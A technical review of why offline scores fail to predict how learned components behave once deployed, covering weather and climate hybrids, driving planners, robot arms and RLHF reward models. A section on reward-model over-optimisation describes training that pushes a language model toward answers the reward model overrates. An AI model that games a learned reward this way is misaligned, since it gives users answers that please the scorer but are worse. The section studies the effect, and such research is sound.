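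The networks were tested without assimilation on 2018 to 2022. The uncorrected model's average error in ice concentration was 17.8 percentage points in the Arctic and 20.0 in the Antarctic. The table shows how much each method reduced these errors.

| Method | Arctic | Antarctic |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained once on stored increments | 1.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Network after three more rounds | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |
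| Data assimilation, which uses the observations | 4.2 points | 5.5 points |

After three rounds, a network that received no observations did about as well as the assimilation it had first learned to copy. It could do better than the assimilation in the Antarctic because its later training targets were sums of two corrections rather than the original increments.

Gregory and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new inputs, which describe how the model evolves after a correction. But the targets also improved, as a calculation with a constant error shows. Suppose the host adds an error B in each cycle, half of any existing error survives to the next cycle, and assimilation removes 30 per cent of the error present. By Bach's formula the average increment is −0.46B, so the first network supplies less than half of the correction needed. When that network runs, the remaining error is smaller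 and assimilation adds −0.25B, which makes the new target −0.71B. The next two targets are −0.84B and −0.92B. The correction doubles in three rounds, although the calculation doesn't involve the inputs. In the experiment, the retrained network's corrections were also larger than the first one's. Retraining a network on the new targets with the old inputs would have separated the two effects.

The procedure may not settle so smoothly. In the earlier 36-step example, where errors grow quickly and the hybrid divides each correction evenly among the steps, the correction would be 1.95 times what the host needs, then 0.09 times, then 1.86 times. Applying only half of each change would prevent these swings.

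Zanna and colleagues would stop the rounds of training when the assimilation's increments are random noise around zero, because the network then supplies all of the systematic correction. Gregory and colleagues stopped after three rounds because of the computation required, although the scores were still improving. The remaining increments were close to zero on average in the Antarctic, but in the Arctic summer the network still added too little ice in some seas.

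It also added ice mostly in the thinnest category. New ice there is only 5 cm thick, and the model could melt it before the next correction, so the ice extent in parts of the Antarctic jumped every five days. The test also left out some feedback, because the atmosphere followed a fixed record and could not respond to the ice, and the researchers pulled sea surface temperatures towards observations.

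### Fitting the equations as well as the data

Nudging and repeated assimilation improve the training examples but do not change the loss. A loss that includes the governing equations can penalise the errors that affect a solver's results.

Turbulence closures show why taking the running model into account might help. A closure predicts the stress, but the solver uses the force, which is the stress's rate of change in space. Suppose the predicted stress contains a ripple-shaped error with an amplitude of 0.001 and a wavelength of 0.01. The stress score barely changes, but the error in the force reaches 0.001 × 2π / 0.01, or about 0.63. *Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (Zhang, Käufer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which stress errors below 0.5 per cent produced velocity errors of up to about 35 per cent.

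They studied the average flow behind six obstacles, including a cylinder, a square and an ellipse. For each obstacle, one network represents the average velocity and pressure as a function of position. A closure network shared by all the obstacles converts the local velocity gradients into a stress. The loss adds up four things:

- the mismatch with simulated or measured data;
- the residual of the equations, meaning how far the forces fail to balance and mass fails to be conserved at sampled points;
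- violations of the conditions at the boundaries;
- a penalty on closures that respond too sharply to their inputs.

No flow solver runs during training. Afterwards, the developers discard the networks for the individual flows and install the closure in an ordinary solver.

For the cylinder, they compared this closure with one of the same form fitted only to the stored stresses. The table gives errors as fractions of the size of the true field.

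| Training | Stress error on stored data | Stress error in the solver | Velocity error in the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses only | 0.230 | 0.680 | 0.066 |
| Stresses, velocities and equations | 0.167 | 0.293 | 0.034 |

In the solver, the plain fit's stress error tripled, while the stress error of the closure trained with the equations rose by three-quarters. Even the plain fit gave more accurate velocities than a conventional closure, whose error was 0.204. The comparison covers one obstacle and one of the four closures in the study.

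Zhang and colleagues then left out each obstacle in turn and trained on the other five. On the omitted obstacle, the four learned closures had average velocity errors between 0.051 and 0.079, compared with 0.215 for the conventional closure. The best learned closure had an average drag error of 7.0 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for the conventional one. Its drag error had been 12.4 per cent on obstacles it had trained on. Errors in pressure can cancel when they are added up around a surface, so a closure can predict drag accurately even when its pressures are wrong.

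Even so, when the developers ran the closure in a solver and fed it raw velocity gradients, the solver had not converged after 500 iterations. With smoothed gradients, it converged in 117. They explain that the closure had trained on smooth fields, while the solver's gradients jump from one grid element to the next. The amount of smoothing also affects the result. Across the range they tried, the cylinder's drag coefficient varied from 1.10 to 1.35, compared with a true value of 1.21. Because the flows are steady averages, the study can't show whether such a closure would stay stable over thousands of time steps.

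### Learning a closure from its effects

Stored stresses are often unavailable because instruments measure velocities, not the effect of eddies too small to detect. *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation* (Dong, Yang and Wu, 2026) trains a closure without them. The paper calls the training offline because it uses recorded data, but it is online in the machine-learning sense because the solver runs during training. Each update runs the solver from a recorded state for 0.4 seconds of simulated flow, compares the result with the recorded states at 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, and backpropagates through the solver.

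Their closure draws a random correction for each state, so one starting state leads to several forecasts. The loss, called an energy score, is the average distance from the forecasts to the truth, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Random draws can score better than their average under this loss, but not under squared error. In the earlier example, a sharp 2 °C feature was equally likely to be at point A or point B. Predicting 1 °C at both points gives an energy score of 1.41, while placing the feature at A or B at random gives a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.71.

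Dong and colleagues compared this closure with a network of the same design in two-dimensional turbulence on a coarse grid. They trained the second network on the exact closure values, using five times as many snapshots. "Matched" in the table is a version of the second network that they chose because its errors over the first 0.4 seconds were similar to those of the closure trained on trajectories.

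| Relative error | Trained on exact closure values | Trained on trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Closure on stored data | 0.043 | 0.152 |
| Flow after 10 seconds, best version | 0.390 | 0.582 |
| Flow after 10 seconds, matched version | 0.717 | 0.582 |
| Matched version, finer forcing pattern | 0.801 | 0.655 |
| Matched version, doubled viscosity | 0.582 | 0.383 |

The best version trained on exact values performed better both offline and in the running solver, which supports the view that offline training works if the data are good. However, its advantage shrank from a factor of 3.5 offline to 1.5 online. When two versions had equal short-range accuracy, the one trained on trajectories stayed accurate for longer, including under conditions absent from its training. This fits the argument that training through the solver teaches a network which errors matter later. But the exact-value version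 in that comparison was weaker than the best one, which Dong and colleagues do not report testing under the new conditions.

### Rules that hold in any state

A component's form can also prevent problems that do not appear in archived data. In *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling*, an early example, Yuval and O'Gorman (2020) trained a random forest offline on a high-resolution atmospheric simulation. Their parameterization obeyed physical constraints, and a coarse model using it ran stably and reproduced the climate of the high-resolution simulation.

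*ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) provides data and software for testing networks that replace the cloud simulations in E3SM-MMF. Its demonstration uses the runs of Hu and colleagues, in which all the fully connected networks crashed the model, within two months according to *ClimSim-Online* and within three according to Hu and colleagues. A U-Net with extra inputs and two cloud rules ran for five years, the longest run that fit in a 24-hour computing job, and the bias in average temperature stayed below 2 °C in the lower atmosphere.

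One rule comes from the cloud simulations, where cloud is all liquid above about 0 °C, all ice below about −20 °C, and a proportional mixture in between. The constrained network therefore predicts only the total cloud water, and the temperature determines the split. At −10 °C, 10 milligrams of cloud water per kilogram of air becomes 5 of liquid and 5 of ice. The other rule removes any cloud above the tropopause, the stable layer that normally caps storms.

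The main comparison does not isolate the effect of these rules, because the network that ran for five years also had a different architecture and more inputs than the ones that crashed. Hu and colleagues tested two designs in between. The U-Net completed the year without the extra inputs or the rules, so the architecture alone was enough to prevent early crashes. Adding the extra inputs improved the offline scores, but large errors still developed online. Adding the rules as well prevented those errors. This is good evidence for the rules as a pair, but nobody tried them on the fully connected networks, and the study reports no run with only one of them. There were also only three networks of each design.

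The rules seem to have helped by excluding impossible clouds. Without them, by the tenth month one hybrid had built up liquid cloud near the tropical tropopause, where the air is far too cold for it. The training data contained no such states, and the network kept extrapolating and failed to remove the cloud. The temperature rule prevents this whether or not the training data contains a similar state. But such rules exclude only states that cannot occur, and the constrained hybrids still had too little water vapour and cloud in the tropics.

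### Beyond the states that were simulated

Researchers who prefer online training can reply that an improved archive accounts for the network's interaction with the running model only near the states simulated to build it. Once the network is retrained, it produces new states. Online training generates new states after every update, while repeated assimilation does so once per round.

Nudged closures can work only with numerical schemes similar to those used in training. Suriyanarayanan and colleagues trained one network for two schemes that artificially damp the flow, with a label identifying the scheme in use. When they ran it with a third scheme that has no such damping, the network kept adding energy to replace losses that no longer occurred, and the energy rose to about 100 times the correct value. Retraining 2.25 per cent of the network's parameters, with an eighth as much data as the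 original training, brought the energy back close to the reference.

That failure is not a reason to prefer online training, because a network trained inside a solver also learns that solver's numerical errors. Online training also does not guarantee good results in new conditions. ECMWF's online-trained networks got worse on 2025 data when they were trained on 2024 data in date order.

The sea ice results are better evidence on how well repeated training handles the host model's response to the network's corrections. The final network ran for five years beyond the training period, in states that its own corrections had shaped and no earlier round had simulated, and it did much better than the first network. A few rounds of training were evidently enough in a model whose atmosphere could not respond. A coupled model can reach unfamiliar states in more ways, and Gregory and colleagues list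 testing in one as future work. None of these studies trained the same network in the same host model both by repeated offline fitting and with gradients through the host.

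## The same gap in driving, robot control and reward models

Most of the evidence for the four premises comes from weather, climate and fluid models, so the problem may be limited to physical simulation. Researchers have also compared offline scores with live results in driving, robot control and language-model training, and the live system reacts differently in each. Other road users respond to a self-driving car, whereas the objects around a robot arm mostly stay still until the arm touches them. Language-model training changes the model to earn higher scores from a learned reward model, so the model tends to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

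### Scoring a driver against a recording

In a self-driving car, the planner chooses the path for the next few seconds. Open-loop evaluation scores the planner offline. The planner receives sensor data from a recorded drive, and its score is the distance between the path it plans and the path the human took, but the car never follows the plan. Closed-loop evaluation measures online performance by letting the plan steer a simulated car. The planner receives the resulting view, and the score reflects collisions and progress along the route.

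Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to predict a steering angle from camera images and tested them in the driving simulator CARLA. The table shows how strongly several measures of offline error correlated with the share of trips completed, among the half of the networks that scored better offline.

| Offline error in steering | Validation images | Correlation |
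|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of errors above a fixed fraction of the true angle | Forward camera | 0.64 |
| Squared error | Forward camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Forward and two side cameras | 0.77 |

The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees after it has veered off course. Adding them fixes the problem with the first premise, because the test then includes states the expert never reached. Changing the error measure, which concerns the fourth premise, also improved the correlation. Adding up the errors over successive steps did not, although a constant steering bias should matter more than random errors.

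Two of the networks had similar offline errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made brief, large errors in turns, which hardly change the average error over a long drive.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found the same gap between offline and closed-loop performance on nuPlan, a dataset of 1,300 hours of real driving that comes with a simulator. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every learned planner in their closed-loop evaluation. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the simulated traffic follows rules similar to the planner's, which may have favoured it.

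### What current driving scores predict

The 2018 correlations did not reliably carry over to harder driving. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 models on longer CARLA routes, using a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. The thresholded error from the table had a correlation of 0.56 with this score. The correlation for another 2018 measure, which distinguishes only between left, right and straight, fell from 0.65 to 0.22.

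Aich and colleagues gave more weight to errors where the model was unsure, and the weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score. The weight was the variance of each model's outputs over several runs with random units switched off. Measuring the variance across several separately trained models instead raised the correlation to 0.80. The method also combines several errors with optimised weights, so the figures are optimistic if the researchers tuned those weights on the same 82 models. In outdoor tests with a remote-controlled car, the unweighted error correlated better with the driving score than the weighted error did.

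Another approach replaces the distance from the human's path with a short simulation. The benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) carries out a four-second plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Its score is

N × R × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

where N covers collisions, R staying on the road, T the time left before a possible collision, C comfort and P progress. Because N and R multiply everything else, a crash reduces the score to zero however smooth the drive was.

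Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the NAVSIM score and distance from the human's path with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes with reactive traffic. The NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop results across eight planners. For distance from the human's path, they report −0.36 across seven planners, but the values in their table give −0.14. With so few planners, neither figure can be distinguished from no correlation.

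The exception among the eight was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame overcautious driving, which NAVSIM penalizes only lightly, but two planners with lower progress scores than SafeDrive beat it in closed loop. According to the paper, the version of the driving score used in that comparison also leaves out the penalty for driving slowly, so the cause of SafeDrive's drop is still unclear.

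*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds off-course states to the NAVSIM approach. After its first four-second plan, the planner receives up to 20 views of the scene, rendered in advance from positions around the human driver's endpoint. The method scores the planner's new plan from each view and gives the most weight to views near where the first plan ended. It doesn't need a simulator that runs step by step with the planner.

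Across 83 planners, this score explained 80 per cent of the variance in closed-loop results, compared with 70 per cent for a single four-second simulation and almost none for distance from the human's path. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring a plan's consequences instead of its similarity to human driving, and a smaller part came from testing recovery. But the planners received exact positions instead of camera images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rendered views are realistic enough.

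Recorded paths can also violate the second premise. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop scores often penalize valid alternatives. If the human overtook a cyclist, a planner that safely waits behind the cyclist gets a large error. The survey also lists controller and simulator details that are missing from the logs, which is relevant to the third premise.

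The strongest evidence that open-loop scores can predict closed-loop driving comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). The researchers scaled up one simple architecture, and both its open-loop errors and its number of closed-loop failures fell steadily with more training computation. They attribute the agreement between the two measures to changing only scale, whereas other studies compare different architectures and objectives. This matches the climate results, in which offline scores ranked networks of similar design well.

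Two choices in the Waymo study made agreement more likely. The researchers first adjusted every model in closed loop until all drove about equally assertively. They also counted a drive as a failure if it progressed much more or much less than the human had, so the closed-loop test partly measured imitation too.

### Robot arms that never start

Robot policies usually learn by imitation, predicting a human operator's next movements from camera images and joint positions. Developers often choose among saved versions, or checkpoints, by validation loss, which is the training loss computed on held-out demonstrations. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared six learning algorithms on simulated and real tasks. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100 per cent worse than the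 best one, according to the summary by Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*

Cowling asked the same question about newer policies, using a real arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The policies included SmolVLA and π0.5, which start from large models pretrained on images, language and robot data. Cowling trained each policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and measured how far its predicted movements were from the operator's on 25 others. Cowling then compared these errors with the results of 930 attempts by the arm.

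In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. The third column shows the correlation that the number of training demonstrations alone would produce. The two rows for Diffusion Policy, a smaller network trained from scratch, are explained below.

| Policy | Error against success | Expected from the amount of data | Attempts in which the arm never moved |
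|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | 96% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | −0.48 | −0.48 | 9% |

The error fell as success rose, but only because more demonstrations improved both. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict success. At 200 demonstrations, ranking the five rows by error nearly reversed their ranking by success. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this reversal is an artefact, because Cowling measured the error over 24 future steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT, and errors grow further into the future.

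Most of Diffusion Policy's failures come from idle frames at the start of the training recordings. The arm is at rest until the operator moves, so the correct prediction on those frames is to stay still, and a policy can score well by holding still whenever the arm is at rest. In a recording the operator eventually moves, but in a live run the arm stays at rest, the next image looks the same, and the policy may never start. Cutting these frames from the training recordings raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although the error on held-out demonstrations looked slightly worse.

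The first premise fails here because no recorded demonstration contains an arm that fails to start. The test room was also dimmer than the one in the recordings. In brighter light, the Diffusion Policy checkpoints trained on full recordings started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2.

Among attempts in which the arm started, SmolVLA's error had a correlation of −0.81 with success, so the offline score was useful for predicting the rest of the task. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal errors and succeeded in 71 and 73 per cent of the attempts that started. Over all attempts, including those in which the arm never started, their success rates were 38 and 73 per cent.

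Validation loss was a worse guide than the error in the predicted movements. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise from corrupted demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do this at every noise level, not how accurate the final movement is. During training, validation loss rose two- to fivefold while the error in the movements fell by up to 29 per cent. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended every run at its first saved checkpoint.

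### Scoring only the steps that decide the task

Even if the arm starts moving, averaging the error over a whole demonstration can give too little weight to the steps that matter most. Suppose a task has 90 steps of carrying and 10 of grasping. Policy A has a squared error of 4 while carrying and 0.1 while grasping, and policy B has a squared error of 1 throughout. A averages 3.61 and B averages 1.00, so B looks better although A grasps more accurately. A different carrying path is usually harmless, but a poor grasp drops the object.

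*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to mark the steps in held-out videos that decide success, and measured error only there. It also smoothed overlapping predictions as the running robot does and allowed small differences in timing. Across 27 checkpoints in simulation, covering current large policies including π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T N1.7, the correlation between error and success improved from −0.61 with ordinary error to −0.87 with the new measure. The checkpoint chosen by ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint, which the new measure picked.

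| What varied between checkpoints | Ordinary error | Error on decisive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Method of fine-tuning | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the action network | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Architecture | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Vision-language model | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | +0.90 | −0.70 |

Each row is based on only three to six checkpoints. Even so, the ordinary error ranked checkpoints from one training run perfectly, but ranked checkpoints trained on different amounts of data in reverse order. For Cowling's policies, error and success both improved as data increased, so the failure depends on the task and policy.

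The smoothing and timing settings that Huang and colleagues chose worked best on these 27 checkpoints, although nearby values gave similar results. In real-robot tests, the measure usually did better than ordinary error. It was less reliable on tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, because a policy then got a worse score for copying the training operator's style. Like any score computed on recordings, it also would not detect an arm that never starts moving.

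### When training searches for the errors

Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its answers get higher scores. The reward model is the learned component, and the training run is the live system. The usual offline score is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher.

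In a weather model, a mistake by the network matters if the run happens to reach the state where it occurs. Language-model training instead pushes the model toward some of the reward model's mistakes, because it raises the probability of high-scoring answers, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them.

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly except for one answer in 1,000. That answer has a quality of −5 but gets the top score. About 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw costs at most 0.2 points of accuracy. Now let the reward model pick the best of N answers:

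| Answers to choose from | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

Every row uses the same reward model. A moderate search against it improves the answers, but a harder search ruins them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall by replacing the human judges with a large fixed reward model, the "gold" model. It labelled the training pairs for smaller proxy reward models and also judged the final answers. For best-of-N selection, the true reward followed

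R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and data. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the result, so the labels matched the true objective by design. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even when people's stated preferences match what they want.

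### How far the preference data can be trusted

The obvious remedy is to stop the search before the peak, which raises the question of how far a given dataset allows it to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence and p the share of answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain in true quality is at most

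σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The data term follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data can't distinguish the rest from average. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the average, so even perfect use of the data cannot do much better than σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above average.

With p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, so a thousand times more data raises the ceiling by only 38 per cent. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

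They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results, although its assumption of independent answers is unrealistic, since a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones.

Penalizing KL divergence during training is a weaker remedy than it appears, because Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy's score but did not measurably raise the true reward.

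### Accuracy and the trained model

A reward model's accuracy still helps predict the quality of the language model trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy on human preferences was the best of several predictors of how people on a public comparison site ranked the resulting language models. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relation in a synthetic setting, where reward models of similar accuracy produced language models of quite different quality.

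*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests two uses of a reward model, which helps explain the disagreement. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the answer it rated best from 16 answers by the same language model. Their accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Picking from answers the language model already gives is a mild form of search, so the first premise nearly holds.

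In the second test, the researchers ran full reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Accuracy distinguished poor reward models from decent ones, but reward models with about 50 to 68 per cent accuracy produced equally good language models. Some of the most accurate reward models gave much worse results. They had been built from a different starting model than the language model being trained, which resembles moving a learned correction to another host. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using the finished reward model.

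Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which errors matter in policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their analysis, an answer's logit, the number that sets its probability, grows at the rate

probability × (reward − average reward)

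Suppose a model gives a useless answer (reward 0) 60 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.5) 39 per cent of the time and an excellent one (reward 1) 1 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.205, so the mediocre answer's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.115 and the excellent answer's at 0.008, and training first shifts the model towards the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's logit grows, so the error helps the model learn to give the excellent answer.

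According to the same analysis, errors on answers that the starting model almost never gives have little effect, at least for a limited amount of training. The limit matters in the example with 1,000 answers, where a long search makes a rare answer common. Shang and colleagues built versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted the trained model's quality better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

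Checking why a reward model prefers an answer may also help. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. The accuracy of their final judgements was a poor predictor of the quality of the language models trained with them, but a score that also checked the reasoning correlated with that quality at 0.947 on one benchmark. A reward model that prefers the right answer for the wrong reason can score perfectly on stored pairs, and reinforcement learning may then produce answers that satisfy only the wrong reason.

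## What evidence justifies putting a learned component into service

An offline score tests none of the four premises, so developers need other evidence before a learned component affects real forecasts, journeys or products. Results from weather and climate models suggest seven tests. The table lists them roughly in order of effort, since an easy test can rule out a bad network before anyone runs a harder one.

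| Test | What a pass shows | Premise it checks | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out data | The network learned patterns that hold beyond its training examples | None | How the host and the network affect each other |
| Forecasts of an unseen period with frozen parameters | The hybrid beats the host in that period | All four together | Which premise failed, or results in other conditions |
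| Runs as long as the planned use | The hybrid neither crashes nor drifts | Inputs and error weights | Whether a stable run is accurate |
| Several random seeds | The result does not depend on one lucky network | None directly | Faults that all the networks share |
| Comparison with independent observations | The gain is more than agreement with the host's own errors | Target | Accuracy where nobody measures |
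| Trial beside the existing system | The hybrid works with live data and software | Inputs and host | Rare failures |
| Monitoring, with a way to switch back | The hybrid still helps after launch | All four, over time | A failure before it happens |

The forecasts with frozen parameters are the most informative of the less demanding tests because they check all four premises at once. Developers have to stop training before the test period starts. ECMWF's sequentially trained networks looked good while they were still learning, then failed on the following year. The test period should also cover every season because the host's errors change during the year.

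The length of test run needed depends on how the component will be used. A ten-day forecast starts from a fresh analysis, so a slow drift may have no time to matter. In data assimilation, each cycle builds on the one before, 730 times a year with 12-hour windows, so the drift can accumulate. A correction that also runs inside the assimilation therefore needs a test of several months, even if the forecasts last only ten days.

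Training with several random seeds matters most when comparing designs, which Lin and colleagues estimated could take hundreds of networks. A weather centre that has already chosen one network can test it directly, but still needs to know how much networks of the same design differ, because every later retraining produces a new one that could be worse.

A trial beside the existing system can expose faults in the live data and software, such as DoorDash's outdated features, but it can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once a year on average has about a one in five chance of appearing in a three-month trial. Operators therefore have to keep monitoring the component after launch, and they need a way to switch it off. If the component is a learned parameterization, developers also have to keep testing the old formula, because it may no longer suit a host model that they have retuned around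 the network.

### Scoring a forecast against the system's own analysis

Weather centres often score a forecast against the analysis for the time it predicts, because an analysis covers every grid point. But the analysis is made partly from a short forecast by the same host model, so it contains some of that model's error.

Suppose the true temperature at a poorly observed place is 13.0 °C and the host model runs 1 °C too warm, so its short forecast is 14.0 °C. A perfect thermometer reads 13.0 °C, but the assimilation gives it a weight K of 0.2, so the analysis is 13.8 °C. Measured against this analysis, the uncorrected forecast has an error of 0.2 °C and a perfectly corrected forecast of 13.0 °C has an error of 0.8 °C. The corrected forecast scores better only if K is above 0.5.

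Farchi and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, which uses a finer grid than their experiments but comes from the same forecasting system. They treated independent observations as the final test. Online training brought clear gains only above the 100 hPa level when forecasts were scored against the analysis, but the online-trained hybrid improved temperature and wind forecasts through the whole depth of the atmosphere when scored against observations, mainly in the northern hemisphere and the tropics.

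Part of this contrast arises because the two results used different baselines. The scores against the analysis compared the online-trained network with the pre-trained one, while the gains at every height were measured relative to ECMWF's standard research configuration. When the developers scored the two networks against observations, the comparison looked much like the one against the analysis.

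In the tropics, comparisons with the two references seem to conflict. Measured against the analysis, the pre-trained network had made long-range temperature forecasts below 100 hPa worse, and online training appeared to degrade them slightly further. Measured against observations, the online-trained hybrid performed better than the standard configuration. The study did not investigate which reference was closer to the truth. Observations also have gaps and errors, so developers need both comparisons, and a conflict between them is a reason to investigate further before deployment.

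### The limits ECMWF accepted in 2026

The batch-trained correction that Farchi and colleagues tested on 2025 forecasts has passed two of these tests, the forecasts of an unseen period and the comparison with independent observations. But they ran only one experiment per batch size, so the effect of the random seed is unknown. Every test forecast started from ECMWF's operational analysis, so this correction has not yet run inside an assimilation cycle.

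The correction made forecasts worse between 30°N and 30°S, so a mask switches it off there, across half of the Earth's surface. The mask is a crude safeguard because it depends only on latitude. It removes the correction from every tropical column, including any where it would help, and leaves it on everywhere else, however unusual the weather.

With three-hourly updates, the correction adds less than 3 per cent to the computation needed for the forecast. The developers think updating at every time step would be best in principle but would take too much computation. With 20-minute steps, it would require nine times as many network calls, which could add up to a quarter to the forecast's computation if the extra computation grew in proportion.

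Farchi and colleagues see no logistical obstacle to considering the method for operational use if it performs well enough, for example in the tropics. They also expect it to need little maintenance. They think model upgrades will change the host's errors gradually, so developers can fine-tune the existing network for each new cycle instead of training another from scratch.

The experiments support the claims that the network improves forecasts outside the tropics in one model cycle and adds little computation. The claim of low maintenance is a prediction, because the study did not fine-tune a network after an upgrade. The nearest evidence is from 2024, when a network trained on older cycles still improved forecasts of the 500 hPa height in a newer one. That suggests that the host model's errors change slowly, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning an upgrade would require.

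### Reducing the network's influence on unfamiliar inputs

A safeguard can also depend on the inputs, like the novelty detector of Sanford and colleagues, which switches the correction off in unfamiliar columns. It stabilised a correction that had crashed its host model, but did not help one that was already stable. When they added a detector to the stable version, which had no wind corrections, it rarely intervened, but the temperature error rose from 1.86 to 1.97 °C and the rainfall error from 1.43 to 1.49 mm per day. These differences are small and come from single runs, so they could be due to chance.

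Heuer and colleagues used a gradual version of this idea for their convection scheme in ICON. Their network has a second set of outputs that predict its own error. The hybrid model compares each predicted error with those on the validation data and finds its percentile, q. It then mixes the network's output with that of the conventional convection scheme:

output = λ × network + (1 − λ) × conventional scheme

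In the version studied most closely, the weight λ is 1 when q is below 10, 0 when q is above 60, and falls linearly in between. A column with a predicted error at the 35th percentile therefore gets half of its convection from each scheme.

In a one-year simulation, the mixed scheme had the smallest error in rainfall averaged by latitude, at 0.387 mm per day, compared with 0.491 for the conventional scheme and 0.600 for a network on its own. The margin is probably optimistic because, of the versions they tested, Heuer and colleagues chose the one with the smallest rainfall error against the same observations. But ICON's developers had tuned the model for the conventional scheme, which probably put the mixed scheme at a disadvantage.

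The weights also provide a check on the first premise. If the live inputs had resembled the validation data, λ would have averaged 0.35, but it averaged 0.67. Heuer and colleagues attribute the difference to a considerable shift in the inputs. The shift made the network more confident, although one might expect unfamiliar inputs to make it less confident. ICON may produce more columns that are easy to predict, or the network may underestimate its errors on inputs unlike its training data. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate novelty detector might be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but say that their method is easier to use.

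Mixing the network with the conventional scheme could also distort climate projections. As the simulated climate warms, the network may become less confident, which would give the conventional scheme more weight. Because the two schemes have different biases, part of the simulated change could come from this shift in weight. Coupling the network to ICON also made the simulations take about twice as long.

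### Steering only the large scales

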